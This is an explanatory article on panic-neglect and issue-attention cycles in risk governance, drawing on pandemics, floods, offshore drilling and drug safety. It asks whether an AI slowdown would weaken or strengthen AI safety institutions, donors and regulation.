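# Panic-neglect cycles in risk governance as a precedent for AI slowdowns

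## What a panic-neglect cycle is and why it bears on AI slowdowns

A panic-neglect cycle is a pattern in which societies respond to a scare with money and reform, then cut funding and lose interest once the danger seems to have passed, until another scare restarts the cycle. The phrase comes from pandemic policy, where health officials use it to explain why governments that spend freely during an outbreak are so often unprepared for the next one.

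The pattern bears on artificial intelligence because, since 2023, governments have created bodies to test advanced AI systems and study their risks while those systems were improving fast. An AI slowdown, meaning a marked fall in the rate at which the most capable systems improve, might give these bodies time to train staff and acquire legal powers. But they might also lose their budgets as politicians turned to other issues.

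### Where the phrase comes from

After the Ebola epidemic struck West Africa in 2014, a round of commissions and reviews urged countries to strengthen their defenses against outbreaks. In November 2016 the World Bank set up the International Working Group on Financing Preparedness, chaired by former Standard Chartered chief executive Peter Sands, to work out where the money for this should come from. Its report, *From Panic and Neglect to Investing in Health Security* (2017), described how the world spends heavily on a serious outbreak and then fails to fund preparedness once news coverage fades. Jim Yong Kim, then the World Bank's president, called this "the cycle of panic and neglect" in the accompanying press release, *After Ebola and Zika, Most Countries Still Not Prepared for a Pandemic* (2017).

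In the preface to the report, Sands attributes the neglect partly to memory, because spending loses priority as the havoc of the last outbreak fades from people's minds. Sands also notes that "the mark of success is that nothing happens", a problem that would remain even if people remembered the outbreak well. A health ministry that pays for disease surveillance and then has no epidemic cannot easily show voters what the money achieved, and it competes for funds with ministries whose results people can see.

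The World Bank estimated that better preparedness in low- and middle-income countries would cost about $1 per person per year, compared with an average annual loss of roughly $570 billion worldwide from moderately severe to severe pandemics. By May 2017, only 37 countries had completed the Joint External Evaluation, a peer review of a country's ability to detect and contain outbreaks, and 162 had not. The Bank counted just two of the 37 that had turned the results into a costed plan, though the working group named three. The evaluation had only been introduced in 2016, so the low number of reviews is weak evidence of neglect. The shortage of costed plans among countries that already knew their gaps is somewhat better evidence. Sands and his colleagues were also arguing for funding, and they used the cycle to diagnose the problem.

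Andrew Price-Smith and Jackson Porecca offered a psychological account of the same pattern in 2016, calling it the "fear-apathy cycle". Ashley Fox, a health policy scholar, explains on the blog *Duck of Minerva* (2020) that their account rests on two mental habits. One is the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge an event likely when examples of it come easily to memory. The other is probability neglect, which Fox describes as misjudging, in either direction, how likely the worst case is. Together they lead people to deny a risk or overreact to it, with little in between. On this account, recent successes can mislead as badly as recent disasters. Fox suggests that policymakers who remembered the containment of SARS and MERS, two other coronavirus diseases, may have expected COVID-19 to be contained too, and forgotten how much work containment had taken.

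Price-Smith and Porecca also gave more weight than the working group did to the harm panic does. Frightened governments may adopt draconian and undemocratic measures, and fear can spread between countries as officials copy their neighbors to avoid being accused of negligence. A scare about AI could likewise do harm as well as prompt useful work.

### The issue-attention cycle

The idea that public concern rises and falls in a pattern of its own is older than either phrase. In *Up and Down with Ecology*, Anthony Downs (1972) argued that American attention to domestic problems follows a five-stage "issue-attention cycle."

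In the pre-problem stage, a bad condition exists and may alarm experts, but the public has not noticed it. The condition is usually worse at this stage than it is once the public takes an interest. Downs called the next stage "alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm." A dramatic series of events, such as the riots in American cities between 1965 and 1967, draws public attention to the problem, and politicians promise that they can solve it soon.

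The mood changes in the third stage, when people realize that a solution would require money and also sacrifices by large groups who benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem. Drivers, for example, produce smog and traffic jams but do not want to give up their cars. In the fourth stage, interest declines as some people become discouraged, some avoid thinking about the subject because it frightens them, and others get bored. By then a newer issue is usually entering its own stage of alarm. In the last, post-problem stage, the issue gets little attention for a long time, with occasional revivals of interest.

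Downs argues that people lose interest while the problem is still in front of them, because they have learned what fixing it would take, whereas Sands and the working group say people forget because the outbreak is over. The difference matters for AI because strict rules on a technology that many people use and profit from could bring on Downs's third stage even if the technology never slowed down.

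Downs wrote that governments may create new institutions, programs and policies while public attention is at its height, and that these "almost always persist" after the public has moved on, often with some effect. A problem that has been through the cycle therefore receives more attention and effort, on average, than one the public has not yet discovered. Summaries of the cycle often omit these lasting effects.

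Downs relied on his perception of American politics and did not measure anything. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested his idea on the organization of the US federal government. It counted 2,071 foundings, replacements and abolitions of federal bodies between March 1933 and July 1982, and sorted them by policy area and decade. Nearly every area had a clear peak. Two thirds of the events in environmental policy fell in the 1970s, and 61 percent of those in defense fell in the 1940s. After the peak, activity dropped but stayed above its earlier level. In the five areas where the periods before and after the peak could be compared, activity was on average 66 percent higher afterwards.

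Governments also changed what they did with the bodies. Peters and Hogwood distinguished three outcomes: maintenance, in which a body carries on with the same task; termination, in which it disappears without a successor; and succession, in which one or more new bodies take over similar work. Successions typically followed a burst of foundings. In commerce, where the New Deal had created many agencies, successions rose from 38 percent of the events in the 1930s to 76 percent in the 1940s.

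These results support a point in Downs that summaries neglect, which is that a government tends to stay in a field once it has entered. They do not show that the bodies could do their jobs. Peters and Hogwood counted organizational changes because budgets and staff numbers are poor signs of political attention, but such a count would not show that a body had lost half its experts. Price-Smith and Porecca, quoted by Fox, called investments in global health infrastructure and personnel "fleeting". Their claim and Downs's can both be true if offices survive but gradually lose their staff and money.

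### Risk, attention, money and capacity

Much confusion about panic-neglect cycles comes from treating four quantities as one. The true size of a risk depends on how likely a disaster is and how much harm it would do. Attention is how much the public, the press and politicians notice the risk. Money is what governments and others spend on it. Institutional capacity is the staff, skills, legal powers, equipment and working routines that let an organization detect a danger and act on it.

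The American War on Poverty addressed a continuing harm rather than a possible future disaster, but it shows that public attention, the severity of a problem, and the capacity and money to deal with it can change separately. According to Downs, poverty in the United States was far worse before the public took an interest in it than afterwards, so attention rose as the problem shrank. The federal government created an Office of Economic Opportunity, which started many programs. By 1972 public attention had faded, but the office still existed. Many of its programs had had significant success, though with far less money than was needed to reduce poverty decisively. Congress replaced the office in 1975.

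The four also change at different speeds. A frightened legislature can approve funding within weeks, but a team that can inspect a reactor or probe an AI model takes years to assemble and can break up within months if its members find better jobs. A poll that finds less public worry about AI would therefore not by itself show whether the bodies that deal with AI had become weaker.

### Three causes of a lull

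A lull is a period in which public and political attention to a risk is low, whatever the risk's true size. The pandemic literature is mostly about lulls that begin because there has been no recent disaster. During these lulls, viruses keep mutating and an outbreak remains about as likely as it was when everyone was frightened, so cutting preparedness is hard to defend.

Attention to a technology's risks can also fall for a better reason, which is that the technology has disappointed. Interest in AI research and funding for it have collapsed before, in periods known as AI winters. If AI systems stopped improving, some of the dangers people expect from future systems would recede or arrive later, and worrying less about them would be sensible. But the systems already in use could still do harm, and progress might resume with little warning. Only part of the fall in attention would therefore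 be justified, and it would be hard to tell at the time which part.

An election, a war or a recession can also change political priorities without any news about the risk. The working group had this in mind when it asked for funding that would not shrink "when donor priorities change". This kind of lull can begin while the danger is growing.

An AI slowdown is different from a lull but may cause one, most naturally through disappointment. In that respect, the AI winters are a closer match than pandemics. But governments had no AI safety bodies to cut during the AI winters, so evidence on how such bodies fare in a lull has to come from fields where the lull had other causes.

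### Institutes and regulators

AI safety institutes are the bodies most exposed to a lull in AI. These government bodies test advanced AI systems and study their risks, usually without power to give orders to companies. Britain founded the UK AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute and has changed its name twice. A regulator, by contrast, has legal power to set or enforce rules. For example, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can order the owner of a reactor to shut it down. An institute that finds a dangerous flaw in an AI model can usually only report it, and the company decides whether to act.

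Voluntary testing has limits even when the company cooperates. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had unusually close access when it prepared its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic kept the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and publish its main conclusions. A government institute has more standing than a nonprofit, but without legal powers it also depends on what a company agrees to show. Companies agree more readily while ministers and newspapers are paying attention. A regulator's rules still bind companies when attention fades, although a regulator that has lost its inspectors may not enforce them.

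### AI progress in December 2026

There is no slowdown at present. METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that the model abilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. METR tracks models' "time horizon", the length of task they can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the time horizon doubled every four months in METR's original chart, and the update, which adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, found some capabilities still growing exponentially. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling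 time changed by less than 10 percent, though the horizons themselves were less certain. Models do worse at work that calls for judgment. AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Earlier in November, METR had estimated that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that, at an 80 percent success rate, estimates extrapolated from METR's chart exceed the task lengths in OpenAI's and Google's internal data by 33 and 41 times. Even in the OpenAI data, the horizon grew between June and October.

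A slowdown is hypothetical, but even people who expect very fast progress allow for one. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) grants that progress might hit a bottleneck, or that the laboratories might stop or be made to stop. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds its own successors. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI to outdo the best human AI researchers in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. If governments chose a slowdown out of alarm, it would begin when attention was at its height, whereas one caused by technical limits might attract little attention at first.

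People disagree about whether governments would use an AI slowdown to build safety institutions, or whether those institutions would mainly lose money and attention. One view is that governments neglect safety in quiet periods, because they fund it out of fear, and the fear fades before the institutions are finished. A more hopeful view is that governments build institutions best in quiet periods, when they have time to train people and write careful laws. Skeptics doubt that history can settle the question, because today's AI differs too much from viruses, reactors and the AI of earlier decades.

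## The case that quiet periods bring neglect

The policy researcher Anton Leicht (2024), in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, warned that an AI slowdown could make politicians complacent shortly before they most needed to be ready. Such a "plateau", his term for a temporary stall, could happen if investors cut funding because AI did not earn enough to cover its rising costs. It could also happen if deep learning, the method behind current systems, suited some important tasks badly and researchers had to switch to another approach.

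In either case, Leicht expected the stall to end, because cheaper computing and better algorithms would eventually make AI attractive to investors again. The rest of the argument depends on progress resuming, since otherwise no stronger systems would arrive to catch governments unprepared.

### How a plateau could weaken safety policy

Leicht argues that during a plateau, policymakers would see companies release few striking new systems and would see few new ways of doing harm. Politicians might feel relieved, and their appetite for regulation would shrink. Companies would also have a new argument against existing rules, since they could say that removing them would boost innovation and get progress moving again.

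Policymakers might also stop trusting the people who had warned them. Advocates of strict rules have often predicted severe harm, and a plateau could look like proof that they were wrong. Leicht calls this a "boy-who-cried-wolf" effect and expects it to damage the advocates' earlier and later proposals. He thinks this conclusion would be a mistake, since a pause in progress is weak evidence of what more capable systems will do when they arrive.

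These pressures would probably reinforce one another. Companies lobby against rules at all times, but ministers have much less reason to resist them once they have stopped worrying about AI and no longer trust the advisers on the other side. Unlike the public in Downs's issue-attention cycle, Leicht's policymakers lose interest because the danger seems to have receded.

Four months later, Leicht gave some reason to think that attention could lapse without a plateau. In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024), he judged that the opening policy organizations saw after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 had probably been too small for their ambitions. AI was still improving quickly at the time. This supports his view that political interest in AI risk is fragile, but it weakens the claim that a slowdown would be the main reason for it to lapse.

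### Two overhangs

According to Leicht, the neglect would do the most harm when the plateau ended. He describes two "overhangs", stocks that build up while AI progress stalls and that developers or users can then draw on all at once.

A slowdown in AI research could create an overhang of resources, mainly computing power but also energy and skilled workers. Many industries want faster chips, so chips might keep getting cheaper while AI research was stuck. Whoever then found a better method could immediately apply far more computing power to it. Leicht asks readers to imagine that companies had developed today's language models when computing was 100 times more cost-efficient. The models would have improved much faster, and legislators would have had much less time to respond.

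A single plateau probably would not make computing 100 times more cost-efficient. If cost-efficiency doubled every two years, a hundredfold gain would take about 13 years. A plateau of six years, about as long as the AI winter that began around 1987, would bring an eightfold gain. The overhang would be smaller if AI companies were the main buyers of advanced chips, because a slump in AI would then slow investment in chips too. But existing data centers would remain, and a new method could spread through them quickly.

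The other overhang is in adoption. When chatbots were new, their flaws did little damage because hardly anyone depended on them. An outage was a nuisance, and a data leak exposed little because users had not yet shared much sensitive information. If businesses kept building AI into their services during a plateau, the next generation of systems would reach a public already used to AI, through software already connected to it. Faults that developers once found among a few curious users would instead appear in customer service departments and office software around the world.

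People would also learn from years of using AI where it fails, which might make them more careful. Leicht answers that a new kind of AI might fail in new ways. Deep learning made AI decisions harder to inspect than those of simpler algorithms, but it also eased some early fears about machines that single-mindedly maximize a crude goal. Safety methods such as training a model on human feedback may work for one kind of system but not for its successor. Governments would then have to learn about unfamiliar dangers quickly, after a period when few officials were paying attention.

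A plateau could therefore be more dangerous at its end than at its start, when the systems in use are familiar and some of the earlier concern remains. Leicht's main advice is to build capacity in advance by giving regulators the expertise, access and tools to follow the field, because detailed rules written for today's systems may not fit later ones. But governments would have to pay for staff and equipment every year, and by Leicht's own argument, the politicians setting the budget during a plateau would have lost interest.

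### Donations that depend on AI share prices

Private donors could keep safety work going while governments neglected it. But some of the largest donors got part of their wealth from AI companies, whose shares would probably lose value in an AI slowdown.

Coefficient Giving has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to causes including global health and AI safety. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, the couple who formed it, were early investors in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), a spokesperson said the couple had moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally.

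The value of Anthropic's own charitable commitments depends directly on its share price, because all of them are in stock. The company first sold shares to the public in November 2026, and the news site TechCrunch put the commitments at about $156 billion when the shares traded near $95. That total covers a company fund, shares pledged by employees and the company's matching gifts. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) calculates that it had fallen to about $144 billion four days later, with the shares at $87.64. If the price halved from there, the total would halve too. The company's seven founders have also pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price, but Anthropic's filing describes these pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

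Only part of this money would go to AI safety, since charities working on global health and animal welfare also hope to receive it. The link to the share price may also weaken over time. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November. Donors who sold their shares after that and held other assets would lose less in an AI slump.

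Coefficient Giving said in October 2026 that it would by default keep no stake in the for-profit AI companies it invests in and would donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, according to Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects. It wanted its funding of AI policy to be free of any financial interest in the companies affected. The Next Web is less hopeful about AI philanthropy as a whole, pointing out that founders' shares, employees' shares and corporate budgets all depend on the same few companies. Anthropic, for example, gave $40 million from its corporate budget in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

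A forum post, *Does EA's funding base have the wrong correlation structure?*, applies the worry to effective altruism (EA), a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good and has funded much AI safety work. The post argues that donations are most needed if advanced AI goes badly, which is also when AI shares would probably collapse. It also mentions the counterargument that a fall in AI shares is more likely to come from disappointment with AI, in which case donations would be needed less. The counterargument fits a slowdown well, since donors would be losing money while the most serious dangers moved further off. But if Leicht is right about the overhangs, safety groups should be preparing for the end of a plateau while they are in the middle of it, and they would have less money from both donors and governments to do so.

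### Voters who reward relief but not preparedness

Leicht gives reasons to expect neglect but does not measure it. Researchers in other fields have measured how voters, households and companies respond to a danger before and after it strikes. None of them followed a government safety body through a quiet period, so their results are evidence about the pressures such a body would face, but not about whether it would withstand them.

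In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Healy and Malhotra asked whether American voters reward presidents for protecting them from natural disasters. They combined the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with records of disaster damage and federal spending in nearly all of the country's 3,141 counties. They separated relief, which the government pays after a disaster, from preparedness, such as flood control. They then tested whether the president's party did better in a county when either kind of spending had risen there in the three years before an election. Their model allowed for lasting differences between counties and for national swings between elections.

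Healy and Malhotra found that relief spending won votes for the president's party. They measured spending as the natural logarithm of dollars per person plus one, and estimated that each one-unit increase in relief on this scale added 0.454 percentage points to the party's vote share. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person would therefore add 0.454 × (ln 11 − ln 2), or about 0.77 points. They estimated that each extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. They found no significant effect for preparedness spending, and their estimate was slightly below zero.

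The preparedness spending that voters ignored was a good investment. Healy and Malhotra estimated that increasing it by 1 percent over two election cycles cut damage in the next cycle by 0.105 percent. The increase cost about $6.7 million and prevented about $49.4 million of damage in that cycle, or more than $7 for every dollar spent. Including later years, they estimated a return of about $15 per dollar. These are average returns, and further projects would probably achieve less if the government had already chosen the most urgent ones. Despite these estimated returns, the federal government spent an average of $195 million a year on preparedness from 1985 to 2004, compared with $3.05 billion a year on relief.

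Healy and Malhotra found little evidence that such behavior arises because voters are shortsighted or cannot see what preparedness achieves, though they could test only some versions of this common explanation. Voters did not respond more to spending in the final year before an election, and they ignored large preparedness projects as well as small ones. They rewarded relief paid directly to individuals, such as compensation to farmers for lost crops, but not relief that served a whole community, such as grants for clearing debris. An institute that tests AI models does not give money to individuals, so on this evidence a president could expect few votes for funding it, in a lull or at any other time.

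The study also suggests that not every scare leads to reform. Relief spending rose after a county suffered more damage, but preparedness spending did not change significantly. Healy and Malhotra suspect that only the most famous disasters change policy, and that even those do so briefly. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 30 percent of residents named repairing the levees and other flood defenses as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent of the city's voters named hurricane protection as their top concern. Some of the drop may be because people could name two priorities in 2006 but only one concern in 2008. In 1965, Hurricane Betsy had prompted a federal project to improve the city's defenses. The government postponed the project's completion from 1978 to 1991 and then to 2008, so it was unfinished when Katrina hit.

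Some evidence suggests that voters do reward preparedness. In the late 1990s the federal disaster agency, FEMA, gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters together with local businesses and leaders. Between 1996 and 2000 the president's party did better in the counties that took part than elsewhere, by a margin of 1.9 percent, although Healy and Malhotra could not rule out other causes. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, which summarizes research published in 2022, argued that legislators underestimate public support for preparedness. Voters may well support it without letting it decide their vote for president. If so, politicians could fund a safety body in quiet times without angering voters, but would gain little from it.

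### Flood insurance that lapses

Insurance purchases show what people think about a danger more directly than votes do, because households pay for the insurance themselves. Gallagher (2014), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, found that Americans rushed to buy flood insurance after a flood and then gradually dropped it.

American flood insurance suits this kind of study. Ordinary home insurance excludes floods, so homeowners must decide each year whether to buy a separate policy. The federal government sets the price, which does not go up when a home is flooded, so a jump in purchases after a flood suggests that people now think another is more likely. Gallagher tracked the number of policies per person in communities from 1990 to 2007. Compared with the year before a flood, the number was 8 percent higher in the year of the flood and 9 percent higher a year later. It then fell steadily,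 and after nine years Gallagher could no longer detect any effect.

The risk had hardly changed. Most communities had decades of flood records and public maps of the danger zones, so residents learned little from one more flood that they could not have looked up. Purchases also rose, by about a third as much, in communities that had stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded one. This increase was the same whether or not the two places had similar flood histories. People apparently responded more to news coverage than to how relevant the news was to their own homes.

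Gallagher could not fully separate two explanations for the decline in flood insurance purchases. Residents may have forgotten the flood, or they may have moved away and sold to people who had never experienced it. Purchases fell back faster in communities with growing populations, which suggests that newcomers contributed to the decline. But counties with many new arrivals showed no clear difference from counties with few. Legislatures and government offices also replace their members, so they could lose the memory of an AI scare even if nobody who lived through it forgot.

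The decline is not universal. Petkov and Ortega (2025), in *Learning from experience*, studied one large storm and found that the rise in insurance vanished within three years inside the official flood zone but lasted in the areas just outside it, where they also found substantial flood risk and where buying insurance is entirely voluntary. One possible reason is that people outside the zone had learned something new, whereas people inside it had only been reminded of a danger they already knew. If that is right, an AI accident that revealed an unexpected danger might hold attention for longer than one that confirmed familiar warnings.

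### Drug companies after serious errors

Companies can also lose their focus on safety, even though they have specialists and written records to help them remember. In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015) used the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia to develop a theory of how this happens. They argued that a serious error shifts an organization's focus to safety from goals such as efficiency and innovation, but that the focus shifts back as the effect of the error wears off, which leads to the next error.

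The researchers tested the theory on companies that introduced approved drugs in the United States between 1997 and 2004. Of the 146 companies, 48 had a serious error in that period, according to UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016). An error meant that a company withdrew a drug for safety reasons, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) refused to approve one, or a drug's label gained a new boxed warning. After an error, companies applied for significantly fewer patents, did more drug testing and published more articles connected with new clinical trials, but this caution faded over time.

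Some of the extra testing may have had little to do with a change of attitude, because a company whose drug the FDA has refused often needs new trials to win approval and will run fewer once it succeeds. The need for new trials less easily explains the fall in patent applications, which fits better with the idea that safety and innovation compete for attention. Polidoro said that no observation in the sample supported the view that a company can be equally good at both.

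Haunschild and colleagues traced the forgetting to causes including staff turnover, reorganization, new executives, pressure from investors and the complacency that follows a long run without errors. An AI company could face all of these in a slowdown, particularly if its investors were impatient for a breakthrough. The drug companies, however, had a regulator throughout. The FDA did not stop them from drifting away from safety, but it could force a company to pay attention again by refusing to approve a drug. Most AI safety institutes have no such power, so an AI company that drifted in the same way might continue until its product caused harm.

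## The case that quiet periods allow institutions to be built

Some AI safety advocates see a slowdown as a chance to catch up, because it would postpone the most capable systems. In November 2024 several news outlets reported that new AI models were improving less than their developers had hoped. In *Slower Scaling Gives Us Barely Enough Time To Invent Safe AI* (2024), the Center for AI Policy doubted the reports, since nobody outside the companies knew how much data and computing power had gone into the models. It argued that even if progress slowed, superintelligent machines would probably arrive in the mid-2030s instead of 2027 or 2028. The Center urged Congress "not to waste that time" and to pass safety legislation.

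Leicht and the Center both expected stronger systems to arrive eventually. Leicht feared that politicians would lose interest before then, while the Center saw several extra years in which they could act. It pleaded with Congress to use those years but did not predict that Congress would.

Others want to slow AI down on purpose. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, gives the basic reason as "Safety progress takes time." It warns that developers could destroy humanity if they build each generation of AI before they know how to make it safe. *An AI slowdown is better than a pause* favors slowing progress over halting it, and objects to progress that continues whether or not people understand existing systems. A government that had just imposed a slowdown would presumably be paying attention to AI. The slowdown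 the Center discussed is a harder test, because nobody would have chosen it and the public might be bored.

### Years of work, months of attention

The main argument for this view is that building an institution takes longer than a scare lasts. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and its first prohibitions began to apply in February 2025, almost four years later. The proposal came 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. If the Commission had waited for the alarm that followed and then worked at the same pace, the first prohibitions would have begun to apply in September 2026.

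Offshore drilling allows a closer comparison of the two timescales. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig leased by the oil company BP, killed 11 workers and began the largest oil spill in American history. In *Reform in Real Time*, Carrigan counted the articles in the *New York Times* and *Washington Post* that mentioned offshore oil or gas. There were 20 in March 2010 and more than 200 in May, but by August, a month after BP capped the well, the number was approaching its usual level. A month into the spill, a Gallup poll found that Americans favored putting the environment ahead of energy production by 16 percentage points. By the following March they favored energy production by nine points, the widest margin in that direction since Gallup first asked the question in 2001.

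One of the main safety reforms after the spill had been in preparation for years before it. The reform required oil companies to have a system for identifying and managing hazards, including human error. The federal regulator, the Minerals Management Service, had worked on the idea with the industry since the early 1990s and began preliminary work on a rule in 2006. The government made the system compulsory in October 2010 and gave companies until November 2011 to comply. It took about five years to get from preliminary work on the rule to the compliance deadline, whereas newspapers lost interest in the spill after about four months.

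Alarm can shorten these times. Within six months of the explosion, the government also issued an interim rule on well design and blowout preventers, the devices meant to seal a well in an emergency. The final rule, issued in August 2012, largely confirmed it. But officials could write the interim rule quickly because the government already employed people who understood drilling, and a legislature cannot produce experienced staff as quickly as it can hold a vote. *An open letter to EA and AI safety on decelerating AI* suggests that AI policy lacks such people. It argues that governments have "barely begun" to set up AI safety institutes, and that very few people in power both understand AI governance and worry about AI's effects on society.

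Reform after a disaster is also slow. The historian Edward Balleisen (2014) observed in *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* that it often takes a decade or more, because investigators must work out what went wrong and officials must then design and carry out new policies. Much of the work therefore falls in the quiet years. In ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), Lan Xue, a dean at Tsinghua University, describes a "pacing problem" in which technology moves very fast and governance much more slowly. Only a long slowdown would narrow that gap much. The Center for AI Policy had in mind a delay of about seven or eight years, roughly twice as long as the AI Act took to reach its first prohibitions. A plateau of 18 months would leave most such reforms unfinished.

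### Rules written in haste

People who favor building in quiet times also argue that frightened governments write bad rules, aimed at the last disaster or the next day's headlines. *Policy Shock* (edited by Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017) is the fullest comparison of how governments respond to disasters, with ten case studies of oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises in the United States, Europe and Japan. The responses ranged from cosmetic gestures to tighter standards and reorganized institutions.

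The editors typically chose cases in which a crisis had led to some change in the rules, so the book cannot show how often crises bring reform. In their concluding chapter, *Recalibrating risk* (2017), Balleisen and colleagues name Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy as crises that may have produced no significant change. They also cite the Acid Rain Program, part of the American Clean Air Act of 1990, as a major change that no crisis preceded. Governments can evidently legislate on a danger without a recent disaster, although one example does not show that they often do.

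Carrigan, who wrote the book's chapter on the Deepwater Horizon spill, found that the government's most dramatic reform changed little. The Minerals Management Service had leased drilling sites, regulated safety and collected taxes on oil and gas. A month after the explosion, the Interior Department announced that it would split the agency into three to separate the officials who permitted drilling from those who regulated its safety. But before the spill, Congress had mostly worried that the agency collected too little money. None of the bills to reorganize it had proposed breaking it up, and some would have merged it with other offices.

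The split took almost a year and a half. The tax collectors already worked separately, mostly in Colorado, and needed little more than a new name. The leasing and safety bureaus stayed in the same New Orleans office and used the same computer system. A senior official told government auditors that staff could still "walk down the hall" to settle issues with colleagues in the other bureau.

Haste also caused legal trouble. In June 2010 the agency ordered companies to inspect their equipment more thoroughly and have their chief executives certify that their operations met the new requirements. A federal court threw out the order that October because the agency had skipped the legally required public consultation. The same court had already blocked a six-month ban on deepwater drilling as too broad, and the government replaced it with a ban with much the same effect.

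Carrigan concludes from the agency's breakup that an empty reform can be useful. The breakup satisfied the demand for action without committing the government to a policy that the public would soon stop wanting, and it left earlier plans for reform open. This supports deciding in calmer times if the public's calmer preferences are the better guide. They may not be on safety, because people can stop thinking about a danger that is still as large as before, as the buyers of flood insurance did.

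Congress's record in the calm before the spill is also discouraging. From 1982 to 1995 it held 22 hearings that dealt substantially with offshore drilling regulation and included testimony from the agency. From 1996 to 2009 it held only one hearing on regulation with such testimony, and that was mainly about drilling on land. The laws it passed on offshore oil and gas between 1995 and 2009 mainly encouraged exploration or aimed to raise more tax. One promoted deepwater drilling before the technology existed to do it safely. Legislators had time to weigh the evidence on safety during the calm, but most had no pressing reason to do so.

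### Preparing proposals before a disaster

The safety management rule shows how quiet periods and alarm can both contribute to regulation. Officials developed the rule over many years when few people were interested, but Carrigan concludes that only the spill gave the government the impetus to make it compulsory. The political scientist John Kingdon described this kind of sequence in a 1984 book on how issues reach the government's agenda.

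*During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) explains that Kingdon divided policymaking into three streams that flow side by side. The problem stream contains the troubles competing for politicians' attention. The policy stream contains proposed solutions, which specialists develop whether or not anyone has asked for them. The politics stream consists of the national mood, the strength of the parties and the demands of interest groups. When the three come together, they open a "policy window", a short period in which advocates can get a proposal adopted. A disaster can push a problem to the top of the agenda, but someone must already have a workable solution to offer.

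Thomas Birkland, who coauthored *During Disaster*, had earlier defined Kingdon's "focusing event" more precisely as a sudden, relatively rare event that does harm or reveals a possible harm, and that policymakers and the public learn of at almost the same time. The 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska, for example, broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which substantially changed how the United States prevents and responds to spills.

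Many disasters have no such effect. DeLeo and colleagues cite research suggesting that a single event seldom opens a policy window, and that windows open as experience of a problem accumulates. They also warn against treating a new law as proof that a government has learned anything, because many laws just send more money to existing programs without any review of whether those programs work. Birkland defines learning as using new information to change either the tools of policy or the understanding of what caused the problem. His *Lessons of Disaster* (2006) lists earlier policy ideas among the conditions for change after a disaster, along with media attention, organized advocates and relevance to a large part of the public. Balleisen similarly suggests that reform is more likely to be significant when a government has already worked on proposals that opponents had blocked.

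These ideas suggest a division of labor in which specialists prepare proposals during quiet periods and politicians adopt them after a triggering event. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to AI. They argue that crises speed up the use of existing institutions and procedures but rarely create new ones. In the financial crisis of 2007–08, central banks and finance ministries could act quickly because they already had the staff and legal powers. They recommend investing before a crisis in AI safety institutes and in agreements that governments could activate at short notice.

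The paper uses WannaCry, a computer virus that locked files and demanded a ransom, to compare responses with and without a prepared institution. In May 2017 the virus infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and disrupted British hospitals. Britain had recently set up a National Cyber Security Centre, which coordinated the response, and the government later centralized its handling of such attacks. Little changed internationally, which Chatham House attributes to the lack of any institution with the authority or procedures to act. The comparison suggests that prepared institutions help, but the difference may also reflect that governments find it easier to change their own arrangements than to agree on shared ones.

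A prepared proposal may not need a disaster to be adopted. American officials had fully drafted an amendment to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of gases used in refrigeration, years before enough governments supported it. Governments reached agreement in Kigali in 2016, and according to Chatham House, the draft helped them do so faster once the support was there. Some writers on AI policy want advocates to prepare in the same way. *You (Yes You) need a February 2020 checklist for AI policy* tells them to have detailed plans ready for the moment when AI suddenly becomes the most important issue in the world. In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, gabsherm adds that they need contacts who can get their proposals heard quickly.

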